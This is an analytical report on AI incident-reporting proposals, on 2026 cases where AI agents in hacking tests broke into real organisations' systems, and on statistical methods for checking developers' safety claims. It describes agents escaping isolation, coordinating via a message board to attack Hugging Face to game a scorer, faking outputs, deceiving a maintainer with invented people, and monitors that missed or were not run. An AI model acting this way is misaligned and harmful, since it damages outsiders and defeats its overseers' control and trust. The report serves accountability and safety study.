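Because the laws leave out most near misses, several people have proposed that developers share them voluntarily, as pilots do. In an early proposal, *How to deal with an AI near-miss* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2023), Kris Shrishak argued that incident databases start too late because they depend on the media, and that developers and users of AI systems should have incentives to report events in which someone prevented harm. He modeled this on aviation's voluntary, confidential and non-punitive reporting. Such a system could reveal that a certain kind of safeguard keeps failing, but it would reveal nothing about a named developer, because the reports depend on confidentiality.

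The Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, proposed in *Message Incoming* (2024) that Congress set up a voluntary national hub for AI incidents. A federal agency, probably the National Institute of Standards and Technology, would collect reports of failures, security breaches and dangerous new capabilities, and only government agencies would see the sensitive details. The hub would also take reports from whistleblowers. Officials could compare a developer's confidential reports with its public claims, but everyone else would have to trust them to do so.

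Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, drew lessons from nine safety-critical industries without settling on one design. They identify seven choices that any system has to make:

- what policy goal it serves;
- who sends and who receives the reports;
- which types of incident it covers;
- how far a risk must have developed towards harm;
- whether reporting is compulsory;
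- whether reporters stay anonymous;
- what happens after a report arrives.

These choices explain why outsiders can judge a nuclear operator from the NRC's reports, which are compulsory and name the operator, but can't judge an airline from NASA's, which are voluntary and anonymous. Whether Wei and Heim's framework would reveal anything about a particular developer depends on the choices a government makes. A developer that supports "incident reporting" has committed itself to little until it specifies which kind of reporting it supports.

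The newest proposal is the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). The Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 100 technology companies and other organisations, published a draft of it on 4 August 2026. Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat helped write it. According to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026), SAFE would collect confidential reports of security incidents and near misses, look for safeguards that fail repeatedly, and publish advice on fixing them. Cybersecurity Dive reports that members would have deadlines for sharing information, such as 72 hours to notify customers.

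An affected customer would therefore learn which company had failed, but the public would not. The public might learn more indirectly, because the draft envisages reusable tests based on past incidents. If SAFE published these tests, anyone with access to a developer's model could run them. A developer whose agents failed one would have trouble claiming that it had learned from the incident behind the test.

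The Linux Foundation cites NASA's aviation system as an example, but SAFE lacks some of the features that made that system work. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) points out that companies that disclose damaging details would have no formal legal protection, unlike pilots. The alliance expects companies to take part anyway because cybersecurity firms are used to sharing information about threats, and an Nvidia executive told Axios that there had been very little pushback. But agreeing with a draft is easier than submitting an embarrassing report, and as of October 2026 SAFE has not shown how many companies would submit one.

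Confidentiality in aviation also doesn't extend to accidents, which go to public investigators. NASA's system passes on any accident reports it receives, so the Linux Foundation is not quite right to describe it as a way to analyse and respond to flight accidents. SAFE, however, would treat both incidents and near misses as confidential. If no public body investigates the incidents that do harm, a company could report its worst failures to SAFE and tell the public nothing, unless another law required it to. The draft says SAFE would respect existing legal duties, so stronger reporting laws would close this gap.

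AI also has very few leading developers, so removing names may not protect them, whereas NASA can hide one crew among thousands. If a report described an agent with unusual abilities that escaped from a test in a particular month, people in the industry could probably guess whose it was. To keep its promise of confidentiality, an organisation would have to remove so much detail that other developers might not recognise how the incident could have led to harm.

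Who files the reports also matters. NASA gets its reports from individual pilots, who can file without asking their airline. SAFE would rely largely on companies, and the staff who decide what to send may not be the ones who saw the event. At Cruise, the contractors who watched the cars remotely knew about the dragging before the people who wrote to the regulator. A scheme that accepted reports directly from such workers, and protected them from their employers, would probably have received a report sooner.

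## The AI agent incidents of 2026 read as precursors

The SAFE draft came out on 4 August 2026, just after a series of the kind of events it was meant to collect. Between April and July, AI agents in tests or training at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) broke into outsiders' computers, or tried to.

These events all bear on the path in which an agent gains access nobody granted and people cannot stop it in time. Under the path rule, each is a precursor if it defeated a barrier on that path. To judge that, readers need to know what the tester had allowed the agent to do, which barrier failed, and what stopped the event. It also helps to know who noticed, how long it took for the victim to be told, and in how many runs the agent had the same opportunity.

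### The warnings before the Hugging Face attack

Before OpenAI releases a model, it tests how well the model can hack. One of its tests, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each task, an agent has to break into a particular piece of software through a particular flaw. OpenAI allowed the agents to attack only that software, and intended each agent to work alone on an isolated virtual computer without internet access.

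The isolation had been failing for weeks before the attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first message between agents to 12 May, when an agent in training left a note on an internal service asking others for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the service became a message board. Agents reached the internet on 26 May, and at about that time an OpenAI team noticed both the messages and the internet access.

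According to OpenAI's technical report, a security tool raised an alert on 27 June, and staff traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the message board. The on-call staff advised that the run could continue. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the service, and investigators found that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI removed that access, fixed the flaws it knew about, and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July. The next day agents were back on the internet and had set up a new message board.

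Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI says the leaders who dealt with the July crash did not know about the message board or grasp its significance, although other employees had seen it in May and June. Something similar had happened at Cruise after its robotaxi crash. OpenAI repaired the software that its agents had broken through, and then kept running the agents.

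Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran commands on 41 of its production machines, took credentials, and copied four private code repositories. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt reconstructed the attack during six days at OpenAI and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two of them work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, both independent research groups. They found that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack.

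Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, so they looked for a way to fool the automated scorer. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how the scorer worked. Agents often wrote in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope or unethical and joined in anyway, though some refused. The effort was pointless, because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not run the check they were trying to get past.

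Hugging Face noticed the intrusion by AI agents before OpenAI did. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports that its own monitoring had caught the intrusion but that it could not identify the agents' owner. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, an alert about activity inside OpenAI's own systems started the investigation that connected that activity to the intrusion. By then, agents had gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI told Hugging Face about the connection on 20 July and the public on 21 July.

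The attack ended partly because Hugging Face shut the agents out and rebuilt the affected machines. Wijk and colleagues found that activity had also dropped significantly by 12 July, because many runs had finished and the agents had learned nothing useful about the scorer. This drop meets the test for luck, since nobody had chosen the length of the runs to limit a break-in.

### Eighty-four days to an email

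Three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, an OpenAI agent entered Australian government systems. According to the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, the agent was researching public spending on medicine when it gained unauthorised access to files on a portal for statistics about Medicare, the national health insurance scheme (Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, 2026). The portal had blocked it, but the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer", Albanese said (Asianet Newsable, *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*).

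OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії* (bzh.life, 2026), a Ukrainian report, cites the defence minister as saying that the portal held only aggregate statistics. The harm was therefore limited largely by what the portal happened to hold. An agent that got past the same kind of block on a hospital's computers could have done much more damage.

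OpenAI's agent accessed the Medicare portal on 18 June, and OpenAI notified the Australian government 84 days later, on 10 September. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which draws on OpenAI's statement and the Guardian's reporting, dates the discovery to mid-August, when the Hugging Face attack led OpenAI to review earlier training and tests. OpenAI was therefore unaware of the access for roughly 58 days, then knew about it for roughly 26 days before telling the government. During those 26 days, on 26 August, it published a summary of the Hugging Face attack that does not mention Australia.

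OpenAI says it wanted to finish its investigation first, but concedes that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. California's 15-day reporting deadline probably would not have applied, because nobody was hurt.

The notice was a five-paragraph email to a public inbox that staff checked once a day. Services Australia, the agency responsible, read it on 11 September, told the national cybersecurity agency on 15 September, and first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that emails and texts show delays and worries in Canberra too. The government's systems had not detected the agent. If Hugging Face had not caught the July attack, the Medicare case might still be unknown.

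### Tests that were not offline

OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July also prompted Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude broke into the systems of three real organisations. The earliest case was in April.

Anthropic had asked Claude to break into fictional networks and told it that it had no internet access. Claude did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the tests. Unlike the agents at OpenAI, which had defeated a barrier, Claude never faced one.

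The models behaved differently once they reached real systems:

- Opus 4.7 attacked a company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In all four runs its reasoning eventually recognised that the company was real, and in none did it stop for that reason.
- Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. Its reasoning had noted that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but then concluded that it was in a simulation.
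- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it found evidence that the target was real.

Anthropic notes that only the newest of the three models stopped, which would fit a trend of improvement, but cautions against drawing firm conclusions. The caution is right, because the newest model stopped in a single run, after it had already broken in.

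Anthropic identified all three incidents on 24 July, notified the organisations three days later, and published its account on 30 July. This was much quicker than OpenAI's 26 days. But the earliest break-in had gone unnoticed for about three months, and neither of the two organisations Anthropic had managed to reach had detected anything.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. This rate is a poor measure of how Claude behaves when it has a real opportunity, because many of those runs may have given it no reason to look beyond its assigned target. The rate is also accurate only if the review found every case.

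Google had a similar incident in May, when a Gemini model gained access to the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test, according to bzh.life. The site described this as the first known case of an AI leaving a controlled test on its own and entering real systems. Anthropic's earliest case happened before Google's, but Anthropic did not find it until July.

### Ten runs in 122

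AISI's incident is the most useful for estimating a rate, because AISI published the number of runs in the whole test. Between 25 and 28 July, AISI ran agents through a hacking challenge on simulated networks 122 times, using seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of those runs.

In the most serious case, an agent running Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented people to pressure the project's maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. On 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test computer and ended every run within an hour of the alert. AISI published its account a week later and has found no resulting harm.

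Ten runs in 122 is 8.2%. Counting the 19 actions instead would nearly double the rate, but AISI explains that most of them came from one sustained effort by one agent, so the number of runs is the better numerator. The rate also varied widely between models. Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the ten runs, or 21% of its 43. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, accounted for the other, out of 35. The remaining five models had none in 44 runs. As a group they clearly did better than Mythos 5, but they had only about nine runs each, and a model with Mythos 5's rate would have a 12% chance of completing nine runs without an incident.

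If the runs were independent, the 95% range for Mythos 5 would be about 10% to 36%. They were not fully independent, because one agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. There may have been only a few separate failures, in which case the range should be wider.

AISI had removed most of the barriers that would normally restrain an agent. It gave the agents internet access to download tools, and it turned off the developers' filters against hacking to measure what the models could do. It had no system designed to monitor the test in real time, and it had not told the agents to leave real people alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the challenge within the rules. The main barrier left was the model's own training, so the 8.2% is roughly **how often that training failed on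 a hard hacking task with the other barriers removed**.

AISI found that in some runs the agent went beyond the test even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the challenge properly, so the faulty prompts do not explain every case.

AISI's rate would be far too high for ordinary use. If it applied to 100,000 everyday tasks a day, agents would attack strangers in about 8,200 of them, and AISI sees no clear indication of such activity outside tests. Most customers' tasks involve no hacking and have a legitimate solution, and the filters are on. OpenAI later found that its production instructions and software could cut its models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Dividing AISI's rate by 100 gives one run in 1,200, but this isn't a rate for ordinary use either, because OpenAI measured the reduction with different models on a different test, ExploitGym.

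AISI's rate is about 1,900 times the rate in Anthropic's review, although both tests included Mythos 5. The tests gave agents different opportunities and reasons to misbehave, so the gap is weak evidence about whose models are safer.

### The cases side by side

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal | Anthropic's tests | AISI's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the agents could do | Attack assigned software, offline and alone | Research public medical spending | Attack fictional networks, supposedly offline | Attack simulated networks, with internet access for tools |
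| Barriers that failed | Isolation; training; response to earlier alerts | Portal's controls; training; detection on both sides | Isolation (never in place); training, to varying degrees | Training; no live monitoring |
| What stopped it | Hugging Face's response; runs that finished | Nobody, since neither side noticed at the time | One model stopped itself; a package registry removed the malicious package | Maintainer refused the code; AISI ended the runs |
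| Who noticed first | Hugging Face | OpenAI, about two months later | Anthropic, up to three months later | AISI, within three days |
| First break-in or action to notice from the tester | 9 days | 84 days | About three months for the earliest | Within 10 days |
| First break-in or action to public disclosure | 10 days (5 by Hugging Face) | 98 days | Over three months for the earliest | 10 days |
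| Exposure | Tens of thousands of agents, no exact figure | Unknown | 141,006 runs reviewed | 122 runs |

Some causes recur across organisations. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all ran their hacking tests without the safeguards that protect customers, because they wanted to measure what the models could do. None of them used monitoring on these tests that would have caught the agents as they acted. OpenAI had monitors that read its models' written reasoning, but it did not run them on these tests. In each case, treating the work as a test removed several barriers at once, so the barriers did not fail independently.

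Impossible or broken tasks are another common cause. The 898 ExploitGym tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. In two of Anthropic's three incidents, Claude turned to real systems after failing to reach its simulated target. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls such conduct "genie behavior", a name that fits agents that pursue an assigned goal by means nobody wanted.

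Of the four organisations that suffered a break-in and whose awareness is known, only Hugging Face noticed. Outside testers were better at finding incidents, and Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that two of them disclosed further cases on 4 August. Hugging Face's discovery also led to several others. It prompted OpenAI's disclosure, which prompted Anthropic's review, and OpenAI's own review found the Australian case. The cluster of disclosures between July and September therefore mainly reflects when people started looking. Companies that have not searched their old test records may have undiscovered cases.

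### Testing errors or steps towards loss of control?

Anthropic concludes that its incidents were "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of alignment. A harness is the software that connects a model to its tools, and a failure of alignment is a failure to give the model the intended aims. A good deal of evidence supports this milder reading, both for Anthropic's incidents and for others. The testers had removed safeguards that customers' models have. The agents were still trying to complete or cheat on their assigned tasks, and Anthropic saw no run in which a model pursued a goal of its own. Even the OpenAI agents that tampered with their records did so to fool the automated scorer, according to Wijk and colleagues, who found no case in which the agents' reasoning for the tampering was about deceiving people.

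People also regained control once they noticed what the agents were doing, and AISI did so in an hour. Early on 20 July, OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and closed the repositories the agents had used for messages. The known harm is mostly stolen credentials, limited exposure of private data and a great deal of repair work.

OpenAI adds that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. This claim deserves less weight because OpenAI improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident, so they ought to do well on it.

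*What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*, a note by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, warned that two disclosures in nine days did not establish an industry pattern. The Google, AISI and Medicare cases make the pattern easier to see, but so far only in tests and research.

OpenAI takes the more alarming reading and calls the attack on Hugging Face a "warning shot". Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, writes in a personal essay on Planned Obsolescence that it might be the last one we get. The strongest evidence for this reading comes from OpenAI's case. The agents' isolation failed, OpenAI repaired it, and it failed again within a day of the restart. Training did not restrain about 700 agents. OpenAI took eleven days to discover that its agents were on the internet again, and by then they controlled part of the company's research infrastructure.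 Wijk and colleagues found command outputs that agents had faked in about 7% of the transcripts they studied. All were small, obvious tests, but the researchers could not rule out subtler fakes.

In AISI's case, the agent also deceived real people without being instructed to. AISI could not establish when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world, and describes the evidence as mixed. The deception would be less worrying if the agent thought the maintainer was part of the exercise, although the maintainer was deceived either way.

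The milder reading is right about the harm and explains well why so many barriers were missing, but it is a weak reason to leave the events out of a record of precursors. A test that leaves an agent unmonitored on the internet is itself a failed barrier. Developers also run their most capable models in research and testing before anyone else can use them, often with fewer safeguards, so if an agent does escape human control, it might well happen at that stage. AISI warns of the same danger.

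The cases still differ in strength as evidence. OpenAI's agents broke through isolation that was in place, and many wrote in their reasoning that they were out of bounds as they did so. The Mythos 5 run at Anthropic is weaker evidence, because Anthropic had told the model that everything it could reach was simulated. The four Opus 4.7 runs fall in between, because they began with Anthropic's mistake but continued after the model had recognised that its target was real.

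### Why these events have no score

To score the attack on Hugging Face the way the NRC scores a reactor event, an analyst would need three more probabilities: that the agents would have gone on to do something far more harmful, that nobody would have stopped them in time, and that their access would have been enough to cause mass harm.

Nobody has investigated whether the agents that hacked Hugging Face would have behaved even worse in other circumstances. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR believes an incident investigation should ask this. But OpenAI and the investigators agreed on a narrower set of questions, which also left out how the behaviour arose in training and whether the safeguards worked. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked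 the investigators to look only at events from 7 to 13 July, so they did not investigate the warnings in May. They also had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although agents running that model had taken part in the attack.

There is only one observation for estimating the chance of stopping the agents in time, the eleven days that OpenAI took. One case cannot show how often a similar escape would go unnoticed for fifty days. There are no observations for estimating the chance that the access would be enough for mass harm.

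The number of agents does not make up for this, because they did not act independently. The 700 attackers read the same messages and recruited one another. During the main part of the attack, more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board quickly joined in. If the attackers were 700 independent trials that ended without catastrophe, the rule of three would put the chance of catastrophe below about 0.4% per attacker. If the whole attack counts as a single trial, the 95% upper bound on the chance of catastrophe per attack is 95%.

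An analyst would also have to decide which safeguards to assume. If OpenAI's measurement holds outside its own test, a score for the test as OpenAI ran it could be a hundred times higher than a score for the same models with production safeguards. For now, experts could fill these gaps only with guesses. Developers could replace some of the guesses with measurements by staging escapes and timing how long their staff take to notice.

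## Testing a developer's safety claim against the record

Outsiders can use the incidents of 2026 to check developers' claims about particular barriers, although nobody can turn those incidents into a probability of catastrophe. A claim about a barrier implies how often it should fail, and barriers fail often enough that outsiders can count the failures and see whether the number fits the claim.

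### From a sentence to a number

Suppose a developer writes that its agents "act outside their permissions in at most one run in 10,000". An outsider could test this in five steps:

1. Quote the claim word for word, with its date, the models it covers and the conditions under which they run.
2. Work out how often the barrier should fail if the claim is true.
3. Find the exposure and the detection rate.
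4. Compare the failures on record with the number that the claim predicts.
5. Watch what the developer does next.

If the agents made 20,000 runs in a month, the claim implies at most two failures on average. Suppose the developer detects every failure and has logged eight. At the claimed rate, the chance of eight or more is about 0.1%, so the claim is very hard to believe. Four failures would be weak evidence against it, because the chance of four or more is 14%. An inspector who rejected the claim of every developer with five or more failures would wrongly reject about one accurate claim in twenty.

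Real monitors miss some violations. Testers could estimate the detection rate by staging 40 violations without warning the staff who watch the alerts. If the monitor catches 20, the rate is about 50%. At that rate, if the developer's claim were true, the expected number of logged failures would be only one, and the probability of logging eight would be about one in 100,000.

Both calculations assume that the failures are independent. If all eight came from one broken task run eight times, they are closer to a single failure, and with full detection the chance of at least one failure is 86%. An inspector therefore has to look for shared causes before counting failures, especially when agents can recruit one another, as they did in the Hugging Face attack.

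If the developer keeps publishing a failure rate of one in 10,000 after seeing the eight failures, the claim is hollow as well as false. If it says that it has fixed the fault and that the old figure is now right, it is making a new claim. By the rule of three, supporting that claim would take about 30,000 runs with no detected failures, or 60,000 if the monitor catches only half of the failures.

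### When silence counts

Developers more often point to a record with no failures. Suppose a developer claims a failure rate of one in 10,000 runs and a critic thinks the true rate is one in 1,000. Over 20,000 runs, the expected number of failures is two if the developer is right and 20 if the critic is. A monitor that detects 10% of failures would log an average of 0.2 in the first case and two in the second. The chance of an empty log is therefore e^(−0.2), or 82%, if the developer is right and e^(−2), or 14%, if the critic is, so an empty log favours the developer's claim by about 6 to 1.

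| Detection rate | Logged failures if the claim is right | Logged failures if the critic is right | Odds by which an empty log favours the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 | 20 | 66 million to 1 |
| 50% | 1 | 10 | 8,100 to 1 |
| 10% | 0.2 | 2 | 6 to 1 |
| 1% | 0.02 | 0.2 | 1.2 to 1 |

Someone who started at even odds would end up 86% confident in the claim if the detection rate were 10%, but only 55% confident if it were 1%. The top row's odds in the millions are too high to take literally, because long before the odds got that high, it would be more likely that the monitor was broken.

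Doubling the number of runs strengthens the evidence from an empty log as much as doubling the monitor's detection rate does. But extra runs don't help with failures the monitor can't detect. If it catches 10% of all violations but none of the hidden ones, an empty log is no evidence about hidden violations.

### The assumption inside a small number

Some claims are about catastrophe itself, so they don't directly predict how often any barrier should fail. They still imply something about precursors. Suppose a developer puts the risk of catastrophe from its agents at no more than 10⁻⁴ over a period with eight similar precursors. The expected number of catastrophes is eight times the conditional probability, so the conditional probability can be at most:

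10⁻⁴ / 8 = 1.25 × 10⁻⁵

The developer has committed itself, perhaps without noticing, to a chance of no more than one in 80,000 that a given precursor leads to catastrophe, and an outsider can ask it to justify that figure. Suppose that after each precursor, a catastrophe still requires that the monitor miss the agent, the staff fail to notice in time, and the agent have enough access to cause mass harm. If the monitor misses 2% of agents and the staff miss 5% of those, the developer's figure holds only if the agent has enough access in no more than one in 80 of the remaining cases. If the monitor misses 20% and the staff miss half of those, the limit is one in 8,000.

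The detection rate also matters. If the developer notices only half of its precursors, there were probably sixteen, and the permitted conditional probability falls by half. The developer could legitimately reply that it has repaired the cause and expects only one such event in the next period, and people could check that prediction within months.

None of this shows that the risk is above 10⁻⁴, but it replaces a single uncheckable number with several others, including the monitor's miss rate, which the developer can measure.

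### OpenAI's count of alerts

In March 2026 OpenAI made a safety claim that included the number of runs it had checked as well as the number of alerts. According to AI News, it had used an AI monitor for about five months to review tens of millions of runs by its internal coding agents. About 1,000 conversations set off alerts of moderate severity, many of them during deliberate tests. None set off an alert of the highest severity, which OpenAI reserves for behaviour such as coherent scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims.

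If "tens of millions" means 20 million, the rule of three puts the rate of top-level alerts below about one in 7 million. The limit on scheming itself would be higher, about one in 67,000, if the monitor detected only 1% of real scheming.

OpenAI also offered evidence about the detection rate, saying that the monitor had flagged every interaction that employees reported separately, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand. The strength of this evidence depends on how many interactions they reported. Ten out of ten would show, with 95% confidence, a detection rate of at least 74%, and a hundred out of a hundred at least 97%. Either figure would apply only to behaviour that employees might notice, and an agent that hid its conduct from them might also hide it from the monitor.

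The March figures covered coding agents and not the unmonitored hacking tests, so the incidents that summer did not contradict them. The procedure starts with a claim's exact words and conditions to prevent mistakes such as taking this claim to cover all of OpenAI's agents.

OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to all customer use of its GPT-6 Astra model with tools. But it also reports that Astra has lower monitorability than GPT-5.6 Sol, which means roughly that a monitor is less able to tell what the model is doing. A detection rate from March would therefore need to be measured again.

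### Eleven months without a filter

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) rated the risk that its models would help someone produce known kinds of chemical or biological weapon as "very low but not negligible". The report attaches no number to this rating, but it lists the protections behind it. They include classifiers, which are programs that check exchanges with the model and block dangerous ones in real time. That part of the claim can be tested by checking whether the classifiers are running.

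The classifiers were not running on some of Anthropic's platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, drawing on the company's next Risk Report, published on 14 August, reports that a setting intended for internal use had turned off blocking on the platforms where contractors give feedback on the models. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced around 133 million exchanges. The same setting stopped flagged exchanges from being recorded, so an empty log from these platforms during those eleven months would have been no evidence that harmful exchanges were absent.

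Anthropic later had a model search the transcripts, and it flagged 1,197 as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming, in which people try to defeat the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

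The search is more convincing about the 62 than about the 378. Anthropic admits that an attacker could probably have got a job with one of its vendors, for example in red-teaming, so red-teaming could have been a cover for misuse. If the 30 came from the 378 and the search found nothing wrong with them, as many as about 35 of the rest could still be bad.

Anthropic now rates the risk that its models posed in February as "low", and says the discovery makes other unknown gaps more likely. The February rating was unsound because it relied on protections that Anthropic's practice did not match. Anthropic apparently did not know this at the time, and the company itself corrected the rating.

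Outsiders can also find a claim unsupported when nothing has gone wrong. The same February report rated the risk from automated research and development as "very low". METR (2026) reviewed that section, with access to some unpublished material, and found that the report did not adequately support that rating. Among other things, METR criticised the rigour of the overall argument.

### How "very low" became "low"

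Anthropic's rating of the risk from misaligned models is harder to test. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) described a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that a model's own misaligned actions would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic used almost the same words for Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In April, after seeing models willing to misbehave to finish difficult tasks, it called the risk "very low" but higher than before. Because "very low" described the risk both before and after an increase of unknown size, the rating does not predict any particular number of failures.

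On 25 June, Anthropic corrected the summary of the system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, changing its description of alignment risk from "low" to "very low" to match a later section. The original wording was only a slip, but nobody outside the company could have used a count of incidents to tell which description was right.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 bases its safety argument on a comparison with Fable 5, which Anthropic had assessed as posing very low alignment risk. It reports no new concerning alignment properties in Opus 5. The card is dated 24 July, the day Anthropic's reviewers identified the first three break-ins by Claude models.

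Three weeks later, the August Risk Report raised the rating to "low". The change came after Opus 5 and before Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September, and it was not a finding about either model. The 1 September system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 repeats Anthropic's reason for the change, "increased uncertainty in light of recent incident disclosures" about how models behave in cybersecurity tests. The August report adds that the company's arguments "likely still support" the lower rating, according to The Next Web, and senior staff disagreed about the change.

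"Uncertainty" seems too mild a word for what the incidents showed, because they were direct evidence against part of the case for the "very low" rating. That part was testing before release, which was supposed to find dangerous tendencies. In a later study of the break-ins, Anthropic concedes that this testing gave no warning of misalignment so severe.

The comparison in the Opus 5 card has held up better. Anthropic built a simulated test with the same kind of misconfiguration as the real incidents. Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in about 80% of runs, and Opus 5 in roughly 30%. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are two configurations of one model, so Opus 5 looks no worse than its predecessor. But when a developer judges a new model's safety by comparing it with an earlier model, any mistake about the earlier model's safety carries over to the new one.

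The study also describes a fourth break-in, by an early version of Opus 4.6 in January 2026. Anthropic's transcripts already contained this precursor when the company argued in February that the sabotage risk from Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible". Its July search missed the break-in too, because it left out a set of runs that turned out to have internet access.

A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. If the scan caught only half of such incidents, the chance of finding all four would be one in 16, so it probably catches most of them. The result is less reassuring about kinds of incidents that nobody has thought to look for.

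Outsiders can still ask Anthropic what it meant by "very low". If it meant no more than 10⁻⁴ over the first seven months of 2026, the four incidents would imply a conditional probability of at most 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ each. Anthropic could defend that figure or explain that it meant something else, and either answer would be more informative than the original phrase.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), dated 9 July, uses equally vague language. It describes safeguards designed "to sufficiently minimize the associated risks", but that sentence does not define "sufficiently", so no number of break-ins could refute it. The attack on Hugging Face, which began two days later, also falls outside the claim, because the claim is about the safeguards for the public launch and the hacking tests ran without them.

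In the preview version of the card, OpenAI makes a more testable claim, that the models do not reach the highest level for cybersecurity in its risk framework. Outsiders could compare the framework's definition of that level with what GPT-5.6 Sol did at Hugging Face, if they knew which parts of the attack it carried out and which parts OpenAI's other models carried out.

### Signs of a hollow claim, strongest first

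Most safety claims will not include enough data for these calculations, so outsiders will often have to rely on other signs. The most useful signs are ones that would rarely appear if the developer had good evidence.

The strongest sign that a safety claim is unreliable is a specific statement that the developer's own records contradict. The operator of Davis-Besse cited inspections that its videos showed to be inadequate. Anthropic's February report listed classifiers as a protection when a setting had disabled them for 50,000 people. Such a contradiction shows that nobody had properly checked the claim against practice, though it does not prove bad faith.

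A claim that the developer repeats unchanged after a failure comes next. It ranks slightly lower because an investigation takes time, and a document may go out before its writers have heard about the failure. A developer can also repeat a claim through its actions. When OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on 7 July, it was in effect claiming that the isolation now worked, but agents were back on the internet the next day. OpenAI did change course after the attack. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that it tightened isolation, network access and permissions, paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning and began rewriting its safety rules. A pause delays the developer's own work, so it is better evidence of a change of mind than a new assurance would be.

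Anthropic has withdrawn an explanation that made the incidents look milder than they were. On 30 July, it wrote that Claude had treated real systems as targets because it believed they were part of the simulation. Its researchers later reran Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript, adding clearer signs that the internet was real. The model's behaviour did not change much until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now says it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude wrote. The original explanation stood for more than a month, but Anthropic corrected it in public, and the last step of the procedure is to check for such corrections.

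A recurring cause ranks third. All four of Anthropic's incidents took place in tests built by the same outside partner, and The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes them as one problem with the supply of evaluations. How much a recurrence counts depends on whether the developer knew about the cause. Anthropic did not know about it between January and July, so the recurrence is mainly evidence of poor detection. At OpenAI, some staff already knew in May about the failures that recurred in July.

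Failures that outsiders find first are weaker evidence, because the victim of a break-in, such as Hugging Face, may be better placed to see it than even a careful developer. In April, an outside tip led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors had obtained an access key and were using its models outside their assigned work. But outsiders' discoveries also help measure how often a developer detects failures. If outsiders report six failures and the developer had logged none of them, the developer probably detects fewer than 40% of such failures.

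The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, made a similar point in a letter to Anthropic, writing that nothing in the company's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the break-ins. Anthropic has since tested its newer monitors on the transcripts. Those that block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably. Another set, which reads the model's reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated.

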